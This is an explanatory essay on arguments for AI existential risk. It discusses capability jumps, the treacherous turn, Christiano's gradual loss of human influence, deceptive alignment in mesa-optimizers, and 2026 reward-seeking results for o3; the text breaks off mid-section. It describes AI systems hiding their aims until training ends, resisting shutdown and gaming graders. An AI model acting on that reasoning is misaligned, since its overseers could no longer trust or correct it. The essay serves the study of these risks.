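# Tom Adamczewski's 2019 essay on AI risk arguments, gradual loss of human influence and inner alignment

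## The 2019 essay and the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capability

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They disagree about how it would happen. Tom Adamczewski's 2019 essay *A shift in arguments for AI risk* sorts their arguments and examines how many rely on the assumption that AI capability will at some point jump far above what past progress would predict. The best-known early case for AI risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), relies on this assumption. By 2019 there were several prominent arguments that did not, though their proponents had generally worked them out in less detail than Bostrom had worked out his.

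Adamczewski wrote the essay in February 2019 at the Governance of AI Programme. According to Allan Dafoe's *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, the programme was based at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed. Adamczewski published the essay as it stood on 25 May 2019, "despite significant flaws", because he was starting a new job and did not expect to have time to revise it. He credited many of the ideas to Ben Garfinkel, another researcher on AI governance. By the time of Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, he was a senior research engineer at Epoch AI, building tests of what AI systems can do.

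Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose views Adamczewski examines, restated those views in "What failure looks like" in March 2019, a month after the essay appeared. Adamczewski did not update the essay, so it deals with Christiano's earlier argument. "Risks from Learned Optimization", by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, followed in June 2019. It argues that training can produce a model with an objective of its own, different from the one its developers trained it on. Adamczewski's essay came too early to assess that paper, and anyone who applies his reasoning to it is going beyond what he wrote.

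### Bostrom's argument as Adamczewski reads it

Adamczewski identifies three features of Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom attributes the danger of AI to the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. He expects a sudden jump in capability (a discontinuity) rather than gradual progress. He also concludes that an existential catastrophe is a likely outcome.

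An example from the book, included in the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, shows what he means by a failure of alignment. Developers give an AI the final goal of making the project's sponsor happy. For a long time it can do this only by being helpful and charming and by earning money, so it does these things, and gets better at them as it improves. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably.

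A misaligned system is frightening only if nobody can stop it. If it is no more capable than the people and other machines around it, they can switch it off and build a better one. In the extended summary of his essay, Adamczewski argues that Bostrom relies on a discontinuity, a sudden jump in AI capability, to get from a misaligned system to the end of human control. He thinks Bostrom needs it to show that a single system could take over the world, that developers could not solve the alignment problem by trial and error, and that an AI would probably hide its aims until resistance was useless.

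### What counts as a jump

Any line of progress looks bumpy from close up, so "discontinuity" needs a measure. AI Impacts gives one in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) An advance counts as a discontinuity if it lands substantially above the past trend in some performance metric. Its size is the number of years that progress at the old rate would have needed to produce the same gain. For example, AI Impacts finds a discontinuity of a bit over five years in the ratings of chess programs in 2007. If the ratings had been climbing by, say, 50 points a year, that would mean a single jump of more than 250 points.

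Applying the measure takes some judgment about how to extend the trend and which metric to use. Nuclear weapons, for example, were a jump in explosive power per unit of mass, but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. The measure is also relative to the pace of the field, since five years of progress is a much bigger step in a field where a lot happens each year. AI Impacts excludes cases in which a quantity goes from zero to something, because otherwise the first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in scooters of that brand.

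On this definition, big jumps are rare. AI Impacts had verified only around five cases, across all technology, in which one advance matched more than ten years of earlier progress. Its researchers reviewed about a dozen arguments for expecting such a jump near AGI and found none convincing, though they regarded the question as open.

One of those arguments concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help improve AI systems and each improvement makes the next come sooner. AI Impacts points out that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, even if the whole process looks like a jump to the people living through it. So a low base rate for jumps does not by itself rule out an explosion. AI Impacts instead replies that feedback loops are common, but very few run fast enough and far enough to dominate anything.

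Bostrom classified the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence by how long it takes. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on his book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Speed doesn't determine whether there is a jump, since a fast takeoff could be perfectly smooth and a slow one could include a jump. People who write about AI risk often fail to distinguish the two, which matters here because some of what Adamczewski attributes to the jump would follow from speed alone.

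### One system far ahead of the rest

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one AI system or group to take control of the world. In Bostrom's account, which Katja Grace (2014) summarised in *Superintelligence 7* for the same reading group, whether a project gains this advantage depends on how far ahead of the next project it is. In the historical examples he considers, leaders were ahead by a few months to a few years. A lead of that size gives little advantage if AI takes decades to get from human level to superintelligence, because the followers reach every stage soon after the leader. But if it takes a day, the leader reaches superintelligence before any other project has begun the transition.

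Suppose, for illustration, that capability is a single quantity and that two projects follow the same exponential curve, one six months behind the other. The leader's advantage is then 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times. The gap becomes this large even though both projects stay on the curve. Grace made the same point without the arithmetic when she noted that extremely fast progress opens a gap much as an abrupt jump does.

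In a dissenting passage he contributed to Grace's notes, Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread. He said that a small group with a valuable invention still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world, and that it normally sells or leases the invention, which is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. One commenter objected that the team would need a far smaller increase if it only had to match the world's armies, or if it stole wealth instead of producing it. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than those armies, and that stealing works only for a group that is better at stealing than its victims are at defending themselves.

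Grace added that AI could surpass the combined efforts of the rest of humanity without any single agent having the advantage, because different parties might control different copies. She thought this was the usual outcome for new technologies.

This part of Bostrom's case seems to depend most clearly on a jump, or on something like one. A system that has to overpower all the other AI systems in the world must be well ahead of the second best, and AI Impacts likewise says that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) disputed this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, arguing that a soft takeoff, roughly the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, could also lead to such an advantage. A few months later he realised that one of his key arguments had an important flaw. In *Review of Soft Takeoff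 Can Still Lead to DSA* he improved the original argument, explained the flaw and revised his overall view accordingly.

### Learning from accidents

Engineers usually get complicated things right through trial and error. Bostrom doubts that this will work for superintelligence, because an AI will resist attempts to change its final goals once it is running. Its developers therefore get only one chance to give it the right ones, as Reason's review *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* explains.

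Adamczewski replies that the number of chances depends on how continuous progress is. If progress is continuous, AI stays at each level of capability long enough for people to gain experience with working systems at that level, see small accidents and fix the misalignment that caused them. This is easier when progress is slower. A moderate discontinuity could lead to accidents that kill thousands of people, but he thinks only a very strong one would create a single moment in which AI causes an existential catastrophe.

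This argument depends on people having enough time to respond to problems, which smooth progress does not guarantee. If AI passed through every level of capability in a fortnight, there would be no jump, but there would also be no opportunity to study an accident, agree on its cause and retrain the system. Adamczewski's reasoning therefore supports optimism about progress that is both gradual and reasonably slow. It also assumes that people can and will fix the faults they find.

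Bostrom had already imagined a world that draws the wrong lesson from AI accidents. In the excerpt, AI gradually spreads through transport, industry and the military. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame the controlling AI's poor judgment, engineers build smarter systems, and the accidents become rarer. Everyone concludes from good data that smarter AI is safer. That is true of accidents caused by incompetence, but the data don't show whether it is true of a competent system with goals its designers didn't intend. The experience that Adamczewski counts on would therefore have to include failures of such systems too.

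### The treacherous turn

Next in Bostrom's story, a team developing a general machine intelligence tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. The AI behaves well, and its behaviour improves as it gets smarter. The team then releases it, with fatal results. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts against humans once it is strong enough to succeed. Good behaviour in the sandbox is no evidence of good aims, since an AI with bad aims also has reason to behave well there.

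He warns against assuming too narrow a motive. An AI might not care about its own survival, because it might expect its developers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. It could even deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure gain false confidence in their next design. The AI with the happy sponsor need not have planned to deceive anyone from the start. It was sincerely helpful until it thought of the electrodes, and only then would it have a reason to hide its thinking.

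The discontinuity matters because deceiving one's developers is a skill, and under gradual progress AI systems should acquire it gradually. For a while, some of them would have the wrong aims and try to conceal them, but do it badly. People would catch them and know from then on what to look for. A later essay, *Continuity Assumptions*, argues that researchers could use such a period to test their ideas about alignment on real cases, and that clear examples of deception would persuade people who had doubted the danger. If capability jumps instead, the first AI that tries to deceive anyone may already be good at it.

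The link to a jump is looser in this case than it is for world domination. Bostrom's story doesn't require one, and the researchers in it raise the AI's intelligence gradually while its behaviour improves. An AI that understands its situation well enough to want to deceive its developers may also understand that a failed attempt would leave it worse off, and wait. Clumsy attempts will come to light only if some systems are capable enough to try deception but not to judge their chances. Gradual progress makes it likely that such systems will exist at some point. How many there would be, and for how long, depends on how closely the two abilities develop together, which the shape of the capability curve does not determine.

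### Risks that do not come from misalignment

Adamczewski also discusses dangers that would remain even if every AI did exactly what its users intended. People might misuse AI, AI could make war between great powers more likely, and competition could erode value as those who give up things humans care about to gain an edge outcompete those who do not. These dangers don't depend crucially on a discontinuity, but he thinks they are rarely existential in scale. A terrible war, for example, can leave survivors who rebuild. It is also less clear why these are problems of AI in particular, since any sufficiently powerful technology could help an aggressor or upset the balance between states.

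Adamczewski wanted people who work on AI risk to say which argument motivates them. Otherwise it is hard to judge how strong the case for their work is or which projects deserve priority, and sympathetic outsiders may spend their time rebutting an argument that nobody they are talking to relies on. People who drop the assumption of a sudden jump can still base their case on the alignment problem rather than on misuse or war. Christiano and Grace, for example, argue that human values could lose their influence over the future even if AI improves gradually.

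## Gradual loss of human influence, the argument the essay examined

Christiano and Grace assume that AI systems will become so useful that companies and governments use them everywhere. In Adamczewski's account, they argue that these systems will eventually cause human values to lose prominence unless people solve the alignment problem before the systems are widely used across the economy. This could happen without any single system taking over the world, because people would hand over one decision after another to systems whose goals differ from their own, and the future would gradually come to reflect those goals.

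Christiano gave an early version of the argument in a 2014 blog post, "Three impacts of machine intelligence". He expected machine intelligence to speed up economic growth and push down human wages. The third impact was that human values would no longer be the only thing shaping the future. Machines that make decisions might serve human interests or share human values, but they might also push society in directions people would find less valuable. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how that could happen, first through optimisation for whatever is easy to measure and then through systems that seek influence for themselves.

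Grace (2022) gives the simplest statement of the idea in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). AI systems far more intelligent than humans would, on average, find power and resources easier to get than humans do, so they would gradually accumulate them and come to control the future. She lists this alongside the possibility that AI rapidly destroys humanity, and says that either would be enough for the wider argument. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* also includes a version without a sudden jump. In this version, people build AI agents, fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and make them highly competent, which gives them the power to achieve the goals they do have.

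### Getting what people can measure

Trial and error works well for goals that are quick to measure. In Christiano's example, a person who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no one can quickly measure whether the help worked. Machine learning widens this difference, since it can search through far more strategies than people can. It also adds to the pressures that already favour measurable goals in companies and governments.

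Policing is one of the cases Adamczewski mentions. As an invented example of how it could go wrong, suppose a city has 100 crimes a month, victims report 60 of them, and the city asks an AI system to reduce the number of reports. The system could prevent 25 crimes, and at the same reporting rate victims would report 45 of the remaining 75. Or it could make reporting so tedious that victims report only 45 of the original 100. Both strategies reduce reports to 45. If the second is easier, a system that searches widely enough will find it.

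The city can fix this at first. When someone notices that the reporting form has become absurdly long, the city adds a survey that asks residents how safe they feel. The system can then raise its score by making the streets safer or by making people believe they are safer, for instance by hiding police failures, so the city adds another rule. Each repair depends on a person who understands what went wrong. Christiano expects that the arrangement will eventually become too complex for people to repair directly by reasoning, so they will hand the repairs over to trial and error as well, with another easily measured goal. By then the police may be keeping complaints down by manipulating and coercing citizens.

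Similarly, he expects companies that pursue profit to end up manipulating their customers and capturing their regulators. In his account, when investors try to use their growing wealth to change the world, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a while. Many vaguely sense that something is wrong, but their attempts at reform are poorly aimed, and educated people disagree about whether the purposes AI systems serve are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this ending "going out with a whimper".

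None of this requires an AI with goals of its own, since the police system does what the city asked and the city asked for the wrong thing. But the more extreme versions seem to need more than a bad measure. To keep the crime figures low for years despite suspicious journalists and angry victims, a system would have to plan around many things that nobody measures. A system that can do that can probably understand an instruction such as "reduce crime and don't deceive anyone". If it deceives people anyway, the problem is more that the system isn't trying to do what the city wants than that the city chose a poor measure. Christiano accepts that there is no clear line between a measure that breaks down completely and a system that was never pursuing that measure.

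### Systems that seek influence

The second part of *What failure looks like* does depend on AIs having goals of their own, or at least acting as if they wanted influence. Christiano compared them to organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Things that try to expand their influence tend to end up with more of it, unless competition or deliberate suppression stops them. Such AIs could survive training because performing well in it is a good way to get influence. He didn't know how often this would happen. He thought it very plausible that it would happen by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would happen almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

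Such systems would be hard to weed out. If people give more responsibility to AIs that seem nice and straightforward, then the best way for an AI to gain responsibility is to seem nice and straightforward. People or machines can suppress these systems only while they understand more than the systems do. Once AIs can outthink humans, other AIs have to do the suppressing, and the same pressures apply to them.

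For a long time these systems gain influence mostly by being useful, such as by earning money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice. Now and then one fails spectacularly, as when an automated company disappears with its money or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources to keep people from shutting it down. People understand the general danger, but they can't tell how large it is and precautions are expensive, so they may wait for a clear warning. If people are good at catching small failures early, there may never be a medium-sized failure to provide that warning.

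The final stage comes when society depends so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many of them fail together. Suppose an influence-seeking system has 1 unit of influence if it keeps cooperating. If it rebels, it will have 10 units if humans fail to recover and none if they succeed. On average, it does better to rebel once the chance that humans fail to recover is above 10 percent. As society automates, that chance might rise from 9 to 11 percent. This small change gives the system, and every other system in a similar position, a reason to rebel. Each rebellion makes recovery harder and so gives other systems more reason to rebel, much as each withdrawal in a bank run gives other depositors more reason to withdraw their money.

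Christiano expects the trigger to be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because society would be least able to recover at such a time. A few systems would fail in response to the shock, which would make the disturbance bigger and cause others to fail, and frightened people would make it worse. Ordinary disasters can look like this too, but this one would leave many capable influence-seeking systems that humans probably couldn't get rid of. Humans could also lose control quietly. For example, military leaders might give an order and find that nobody carries it out, then run into the same problem when they try to respond.

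This is a treacherous turn by a whole population of AIs. They turn on people once people have become dependent enough on them, rather than once the AI is strong enough, as in Bostrom's version. Human control can therefore collapse quite suddenly even though AI capability has grown smoothly.

### The gap between AIs and humans

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, summarised Adamczewski's essay in the Alignment Newsletter's *How arguments for AI risk have changed over time* and explained why the argument doesn't need a jump in AI capabilities. Gradual loss of influence depends on the difference in intelligence between AIs and humans, whereas a decisive strategic advantage depends on the difference between the most intelligent agent and the next most intelligent ones.

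The gap in capability between AI systems and unaided humans can grow very large without any sudden jump. If AI capability doubles every year, a rival six months behind the leading system stays close to it, while humans stay roughly where they are. Ten years after the leading system matches humans, it is about 1,000 times as capable as they are, and its rival is about 700 times as capable. Competition between the two does little for humans if neither has goals that match human goals.

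The number of AI systems matters as well as their ability. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that a misaligned AI is not that different from a bad employee, except that there might be 100 billion AI systems at about human level and only 10 billion people. He granted that some social arrangement might still keep the AIs from getting their way, but his best guess was that they would get it. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* compares humans in such a world to plants, because people would seem to move roughly that slowly to a fast enough mind, and argues that such a mind would find it really hard not to just take their things.

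All this assumes that the AIs' goals are sufficiently bad. Grace points out that humans also differ in their values, and that a future run by AIs whose values fall within the human range might be no worse than one run by other people. Nobody knows how close to human values an AI's values need to be. She also imagines an economy full of AIs that make films, direct traffic or raise Walmart's profits, and behave like someone doing that job instead of trying to reorganise the universe around it. The gap between AIs and humans would then be huge, but it wouldn't obviously lead to disaster.

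A gradual loss of influence could still be fast. Christiano told Filan that his best guess was one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour essentially obsolete. His main reason was that the cost of getting the same performance from an AI system tends to halve in something like a year. That matters little while AI does a small part of the world's work, but once AIs can replace researchers and labourers, doubling their number is a bit like doubling the number of people. He added that people who think about alignment mostly expected a shorter interval.

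The story needs some time, because it takes place in a world where AI is already widely used. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* says that if takeoff is slow, AI will have changed the economy a great deal before it becomes superhuman. Christiano thought wide deployment was less likely the faster takeoff went. If it was fast enough, he expected something closer to the older story of a single powerful AI, with the same basic problems arising inside one laboratory. He thought faster progress would make these problems worse, but he was still scared even if there were several years.

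### Why not fix it early?

If AI improves gradually, misaligned systems will at first be too weak to do much damage. According to Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the essay doesn't explain why people couldn't fix the misalignment at that stage. The question arises naturally from Adamczewski's view that gradual progress lets people learn from small accidents.

Shah objected that people may be able to see that an early system is misaligned without knowing how to fix it. Meanwhile, the system may be "aligned enough" to be worth using at its current level of ability. Grace gives the example of an AI whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue. It could make money for the company for some time before it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. Managers might know about the flaw from the start and still have no good commercial reason to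 switch the system off.

By the time people have a reason to take back what they have delegated to AI, they may not be able to. In the interview with Filan, Christiano gave two reasons why this delegation is hard to reverse. People may have no comparably efficient alternative, so anyone who opts out alone loses to those who don't. They may also be unsure whether things are going badly until AI systems already control the means people could have used to delegate to someone else. Christiano compared humans to a rich man who gives instructions to his subordinates and finds that nothing ever happens. The man doesn't know whom to talk to or hold accountable, though on paper he still has all his money.

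One commenter on the Adamczewski essay described how early warnings could fail to prevent a catastrophe even if everyone saw them. In this scenario, AI accidents get worse for years or even decades, but alignment is very hard, or safe systems are much less powerful than unsafe ones and people can't resist tinkering with the unsafe ones. Each accident sets off a bitter political dispute. Some countries ban the research, while others speed it up because they think smarter systems will help with alignment. The accidents keep getting bigger until one is an existential catastrophe. The commenter was fairly confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough to avoid this, but was less sure about faster takeoffs, and Christiano's figure is only one to five years.

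Shah still expected people to cope. In his summary of the essay, he attributed this mostly to a general faith in humanity's ability to deal with problems, and said nobody had a good concrete account of why this one wouldn't arise or how people would fix it. In a later issue of the newsletter, *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* (people who prioritise the long-run future), he said people would foresee the problems and solve them, because nobody wants to build unaligned AI. He thought the likely crux was whether machine learning researchers would really solve them or would apply patches that stop working as systems grow more capable.

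The police system was patched each time, and each patch worked for a while. If most early fixes work only temporarily, a long period of gradual progress will give people plenty of practice at patching and lead them to believe, wrongly, that they have the problem under control. If researchers find fixes that carry over to stronger systems, the argument loses most of its force. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee either outcome.

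### How bad it would be

Adamczewski noted that Christiano and Grace appeared to take no position on whether the harm would count as an existential risk. Christiano's approach to measuring losses helps explain this. He told Filan that he draws no sharp line between moderate and drastic losses and often thinks instead about what fraction of humanity's potential people should expect to lose. In 2021 he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, which already accounts for the chance that alignment succeeds. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he had said 10 percent and called it "kind of a random number".

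An expected loss of 15 percent could be a 15 percent chance of losing everything or a certain loss of 15 percent. Only the first is a risk of existential catastrophe in the usual sense. Christiano seems to have had something closer to the first in mind, because he said in other answers that he would expect a loss close to 100 percent if alignment failed as badly as possible, though he thought the result would probably still be a little better than a barren earth.

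### Losing influence to AIs that do as they are told

Both parts of Christiano's story involve AI systems that pursue the wrong thing. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that humans could lose their influence even if no individual system is misaligned. They say economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that depends on its citizens' work has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

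AI weakens that reason by doing the work instead. Imagine a state that used to live on income tax and now gets most of its revenue from a few automated companies. Even if every AI in those companies follows its instructions, the state has less to lose by ignoring its citizens and more to lose by annoying the companies, so the rules gradually change in the companies' favour. Richer companies can then pay for more persuasion, which makes further changes easier. Kulveit and colleagues think such effects could reinforce one another across the economy, politics and culture until the loss of human influence was effectively irreversible.

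One objection is that aligned AIs would be excellent advisers, which could warn people that they were losing power and help them organise to keep it. This would help, but good advice to individuals doesn't always solve a collective problem. A shop owner's AI might truthfully tell her that automation is weakening ordinary people's position, and also that her shop will close if she doesn't automate. So the objection is strongest if AI also makes it easier for people to reach and enforce agreements.

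People can also keep power after others stop needing their labour, as pensioners do through votes and property rights. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and so want those rights to last. AI systems that replaced everyone's labour would have no such reason to preserve them. It is hard to judge whether legal rights alone would protect people's power for generations, because no society has relied on them alone for nearly its whole population.

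In Adamczewski's scheme, this argument comes closest to value erosion from competition, one of the dangers he thought would rarely be existential. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a process driven largely by competition, but they think it could end in an existential catastrophe, the permanent disempowerment of humanity. This could happen without a jump in AI capability, as long as AI eventually became a cheaper substitute for people in most of the roles that make institutions depend on them.

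## Inner alignment, an argument published after the essay

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence to AI systems that all follow instructions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to expect that some systems won't follow instructions, even if developers reward exactly the right thing in training. Training selects a model for how well it performs, so the model may end up with its own objective that merely happened to produce good performance.

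### Two optimizers and two objectives

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on how the system works inside, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching.

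Machine learning always involves at least one optimizer, the learning algorithm, which adjusts a network's parameters to improve the network's score on an objective that programmers specify. In the paper's terms, the algorithm is the base optimizer and its objective is the base objective. The algorithm may sometimes find a network that runs a search of its own, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. Such a network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective of its search, which nobody writes down, is its mesa-objective.

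The paper compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced brains that motivate them to seek food and company and avoid pain. People who decide not to have children use those brains to pursue their own goals at the expense of passing on their genes.

Alignment then becomes two problems. Outer alignment is getting the base objective to match what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. The police system that makes crimes tedious to report could be purely a failure of outer alignment, because the city asked for fewer reports. Even if the city found a perfect measure of safety, it would still have to worry about inner alignment.

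### When training favours search

Many networks don't need to search. A few fixed rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be useful when a network must handle many different situations, and use a toy model to explain why.

Suppose the base optimizer has P bits of optimization power to spend, where each bit halves the set of candidates. It can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure into the network, which then contributes x bits in every situation the network meets. It spends the rest on tuning ready-made responses, and has to divide that among N situations that each need a different response. Each situation therefore gets

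(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this as large as possible.

As an invented example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x squared. With 10 situations, the best x is 5, and search supplies 5 of about 1,000 bits. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, and search supplies 50 of 125 bits. With 1,000 situations, all of P goes into search.

Learning algorithms also tend to find simple solutions, and a short program that can solve any maze may be simpler than a list of every turn in one long maze. Training a network to predict people may also lead it to plan, because people plan, and a network that can model planning may be able to reuse the same machinery to plan for itself. But learning algorithms improve a network in small steps, so they may never produce a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place.

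The paper suggests that developers could make mesa-optimizers less likely by building many narrow AI services instead of one general system. The leading developers have since done the opposite and train general models on a wide range of tasks.

### Good scores with the wrong objective

An agent could be trained to reach the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. It would get a perfect score whether its goal was to reach doors or to reach red things. In a maze with a blue door and some red furniture, an agent with the second goal would navigate competently to the furniture.

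The learning algorithm can't distinguish between these agents because it evaluates only their behavior. Usually many objectives fit the training data, but only a few of them would still be right in other situations. The wrong ones may also be easier to learn, because an agent that pursues a rough proxy doesn't have to work out how each action affects the real objective.

The paper's other examples are cleaning robots. One robot's goal is to sweep dusty floors, and it cleans well until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Another's goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans well until it learns enough physics to correct that belief. Better understanding makes the robots behave worse, as it does with Bostrom's AI and its happy sponsor.

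### Deceptive alignment

If the red-seeking agent meets a blue door while it is still in training, it gets a low score and training changes it. A model that understood this could avoid the change by scoring well on purpose. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and say that in its most extreme form it could lead to Bostrom's treacherous turn. They identify Christiano's influence-seeking systems as an example. For deceptive alignment to occur, they propose, three things must be true:

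- The model's objective extends across parameter updates, so it cares about what happens after training has changed it.
- The model can represent the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
- The model expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, either because training ends or because of something the model does.

A model has no reason to protect its objective if that objective covers only the present episode. It also has no reason to delay pursuing its objective if it has no information about what training selects for, or if it predicts that training will never end.

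Their toy example is an agent that starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible, but the agent wants to reach corner B, at the top right. It will run five times. The first two runs are training, and if the agent makes a wrong move in either, training changes it so that it wants A from then on. The agent knows all this and wants to reach B in as many runs as possible.

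If the agent goes to B in the first run, training changes it and it goes to A in the other four, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A in both training runs, training doesn't change it and it reaches B in the remaining three. Waiting is better whenever more than one run follows training, because the agent reaches B in each of those runs. Anyone watching the training would see two perfect runs, just as they would with an agent whose goal was A.

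Suppose, though, that the agent wrongly thinks training ends after the first run. It goes to A, then to B, and its mistake is detected because training is still under way. According to the paper, mistakes like this keep up some pressure on a model's objective to become more compatible with the base objective. Once a model stops making them, its objective hardly affects its behavior in training, so there is little pressure on the objective to change, and it may stay roughly the same.

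Hubinger and colleagues think that a model that meets the three conditions is more likely to end up deceptive than aligned, because more objectives fit the training data than are right. They distinguish whether the conditions are possible from whether they are likely, and say it is unclear when training would encourage an objective that extends across updates. The most plausible case they can think of is training on tasks where actions in one episode affect later episodes.

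### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

Adamczewski didn't assess this argument, so what follows applies his test to it and does not report his view.

An agent can learn the wrong objective without a sudden jump in capability. It can learn to seek red things at almost any level of ability, and the pressures towards search in the toy model increase steadily as tasks become more varied. But developers can fix a wrong objective that shows up in behaviour. They can add some blue doors, see the agent walk to the red furniture instead, and retrain it. Adamczewski holds that a discontinuity is crucial to the claim that such trial and error will fail.

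Deceptive alignment is a way for testing to fail without a sudden jump in capability. Suppose developers think there is a 10 percent chance that a model is deceptive, and they run 100 tests that an aligned model would always pass. If a deceptive model would slip up in 5 percent of tests, 100 passes in a row lower the chance that the model is deceptive to less than 0.1 percent. If it would slip up once in 10,000 tests, the same passes lower the chance only to 9.9 percent. So the reassurance from a clean record depends on how good the model would be at deception, and capability could have grown quite smoothly between the two cases.

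As with the treacherous turn, one could reply that under gradual progress developers will catch clumsy deceivers first. This assumes that there is a clumsy stage, that developers recognise it, and that their response changes what the model wants. In the grid example the response does change this, because the example is set up so that a wrong move replaces the agent's objective. Real training makes whatever led to the low score less likely. The model might stop wanting B, or it might get better at recognising when it is in training, and these would look the same from outside.

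People who expect the reply to fail have to assume that the clumsy stage is short or easy to miss, or that correcting clumsy models mostly teaches them to hide. They also have to assume that training produces objectives that extend across updates. Deceptive skill has to improve faster than detection, but that could happen with or without a jump in capability.

### Models that act on what the grader rewards

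The 2019 paper stated with certainty that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. Researchers can now test more directly what large models have learned to pursue. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is known as reward-seeking. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what developers want.

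In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated them by giving models false beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The two parties' preferences had to conflict because a model that learns only what the grader likes may reasonably infer that users like it too.

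They applied this to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. An early snapshot broke it 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87 and 9 percent.

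The same trend appeared when the documents dealt with trivial points of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users or the leadership. Little changed when the documents set users against the leadership, with no grader involved. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please one party, and it identified the right party on short programming tasks.

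I count this as evidence of a learned objective in a modest sense, because what the model did depended on what it believed the grader wanted, and it followed that belief against its developers' wishes. It's much less clear that this is deceptive alignment. The result suggests that models can represent what training selects them for, but it doesn't show that o3 cared about anything beyond the current task or was waiting for training to end. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal, and the method does not distinguish these.

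The result may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this to refute the original finding, but it is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning of this type makes a model a reward-seeker.

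### Why reward-seeking might spread

Training can make a trait more common even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Roughly, a trait spreads in proportion to its covariance with success. The paper tests the idea first on a simple simulated policy, where traits that correlated positively with reward increased and traits that correlated negatively decreased, and then on small language models.

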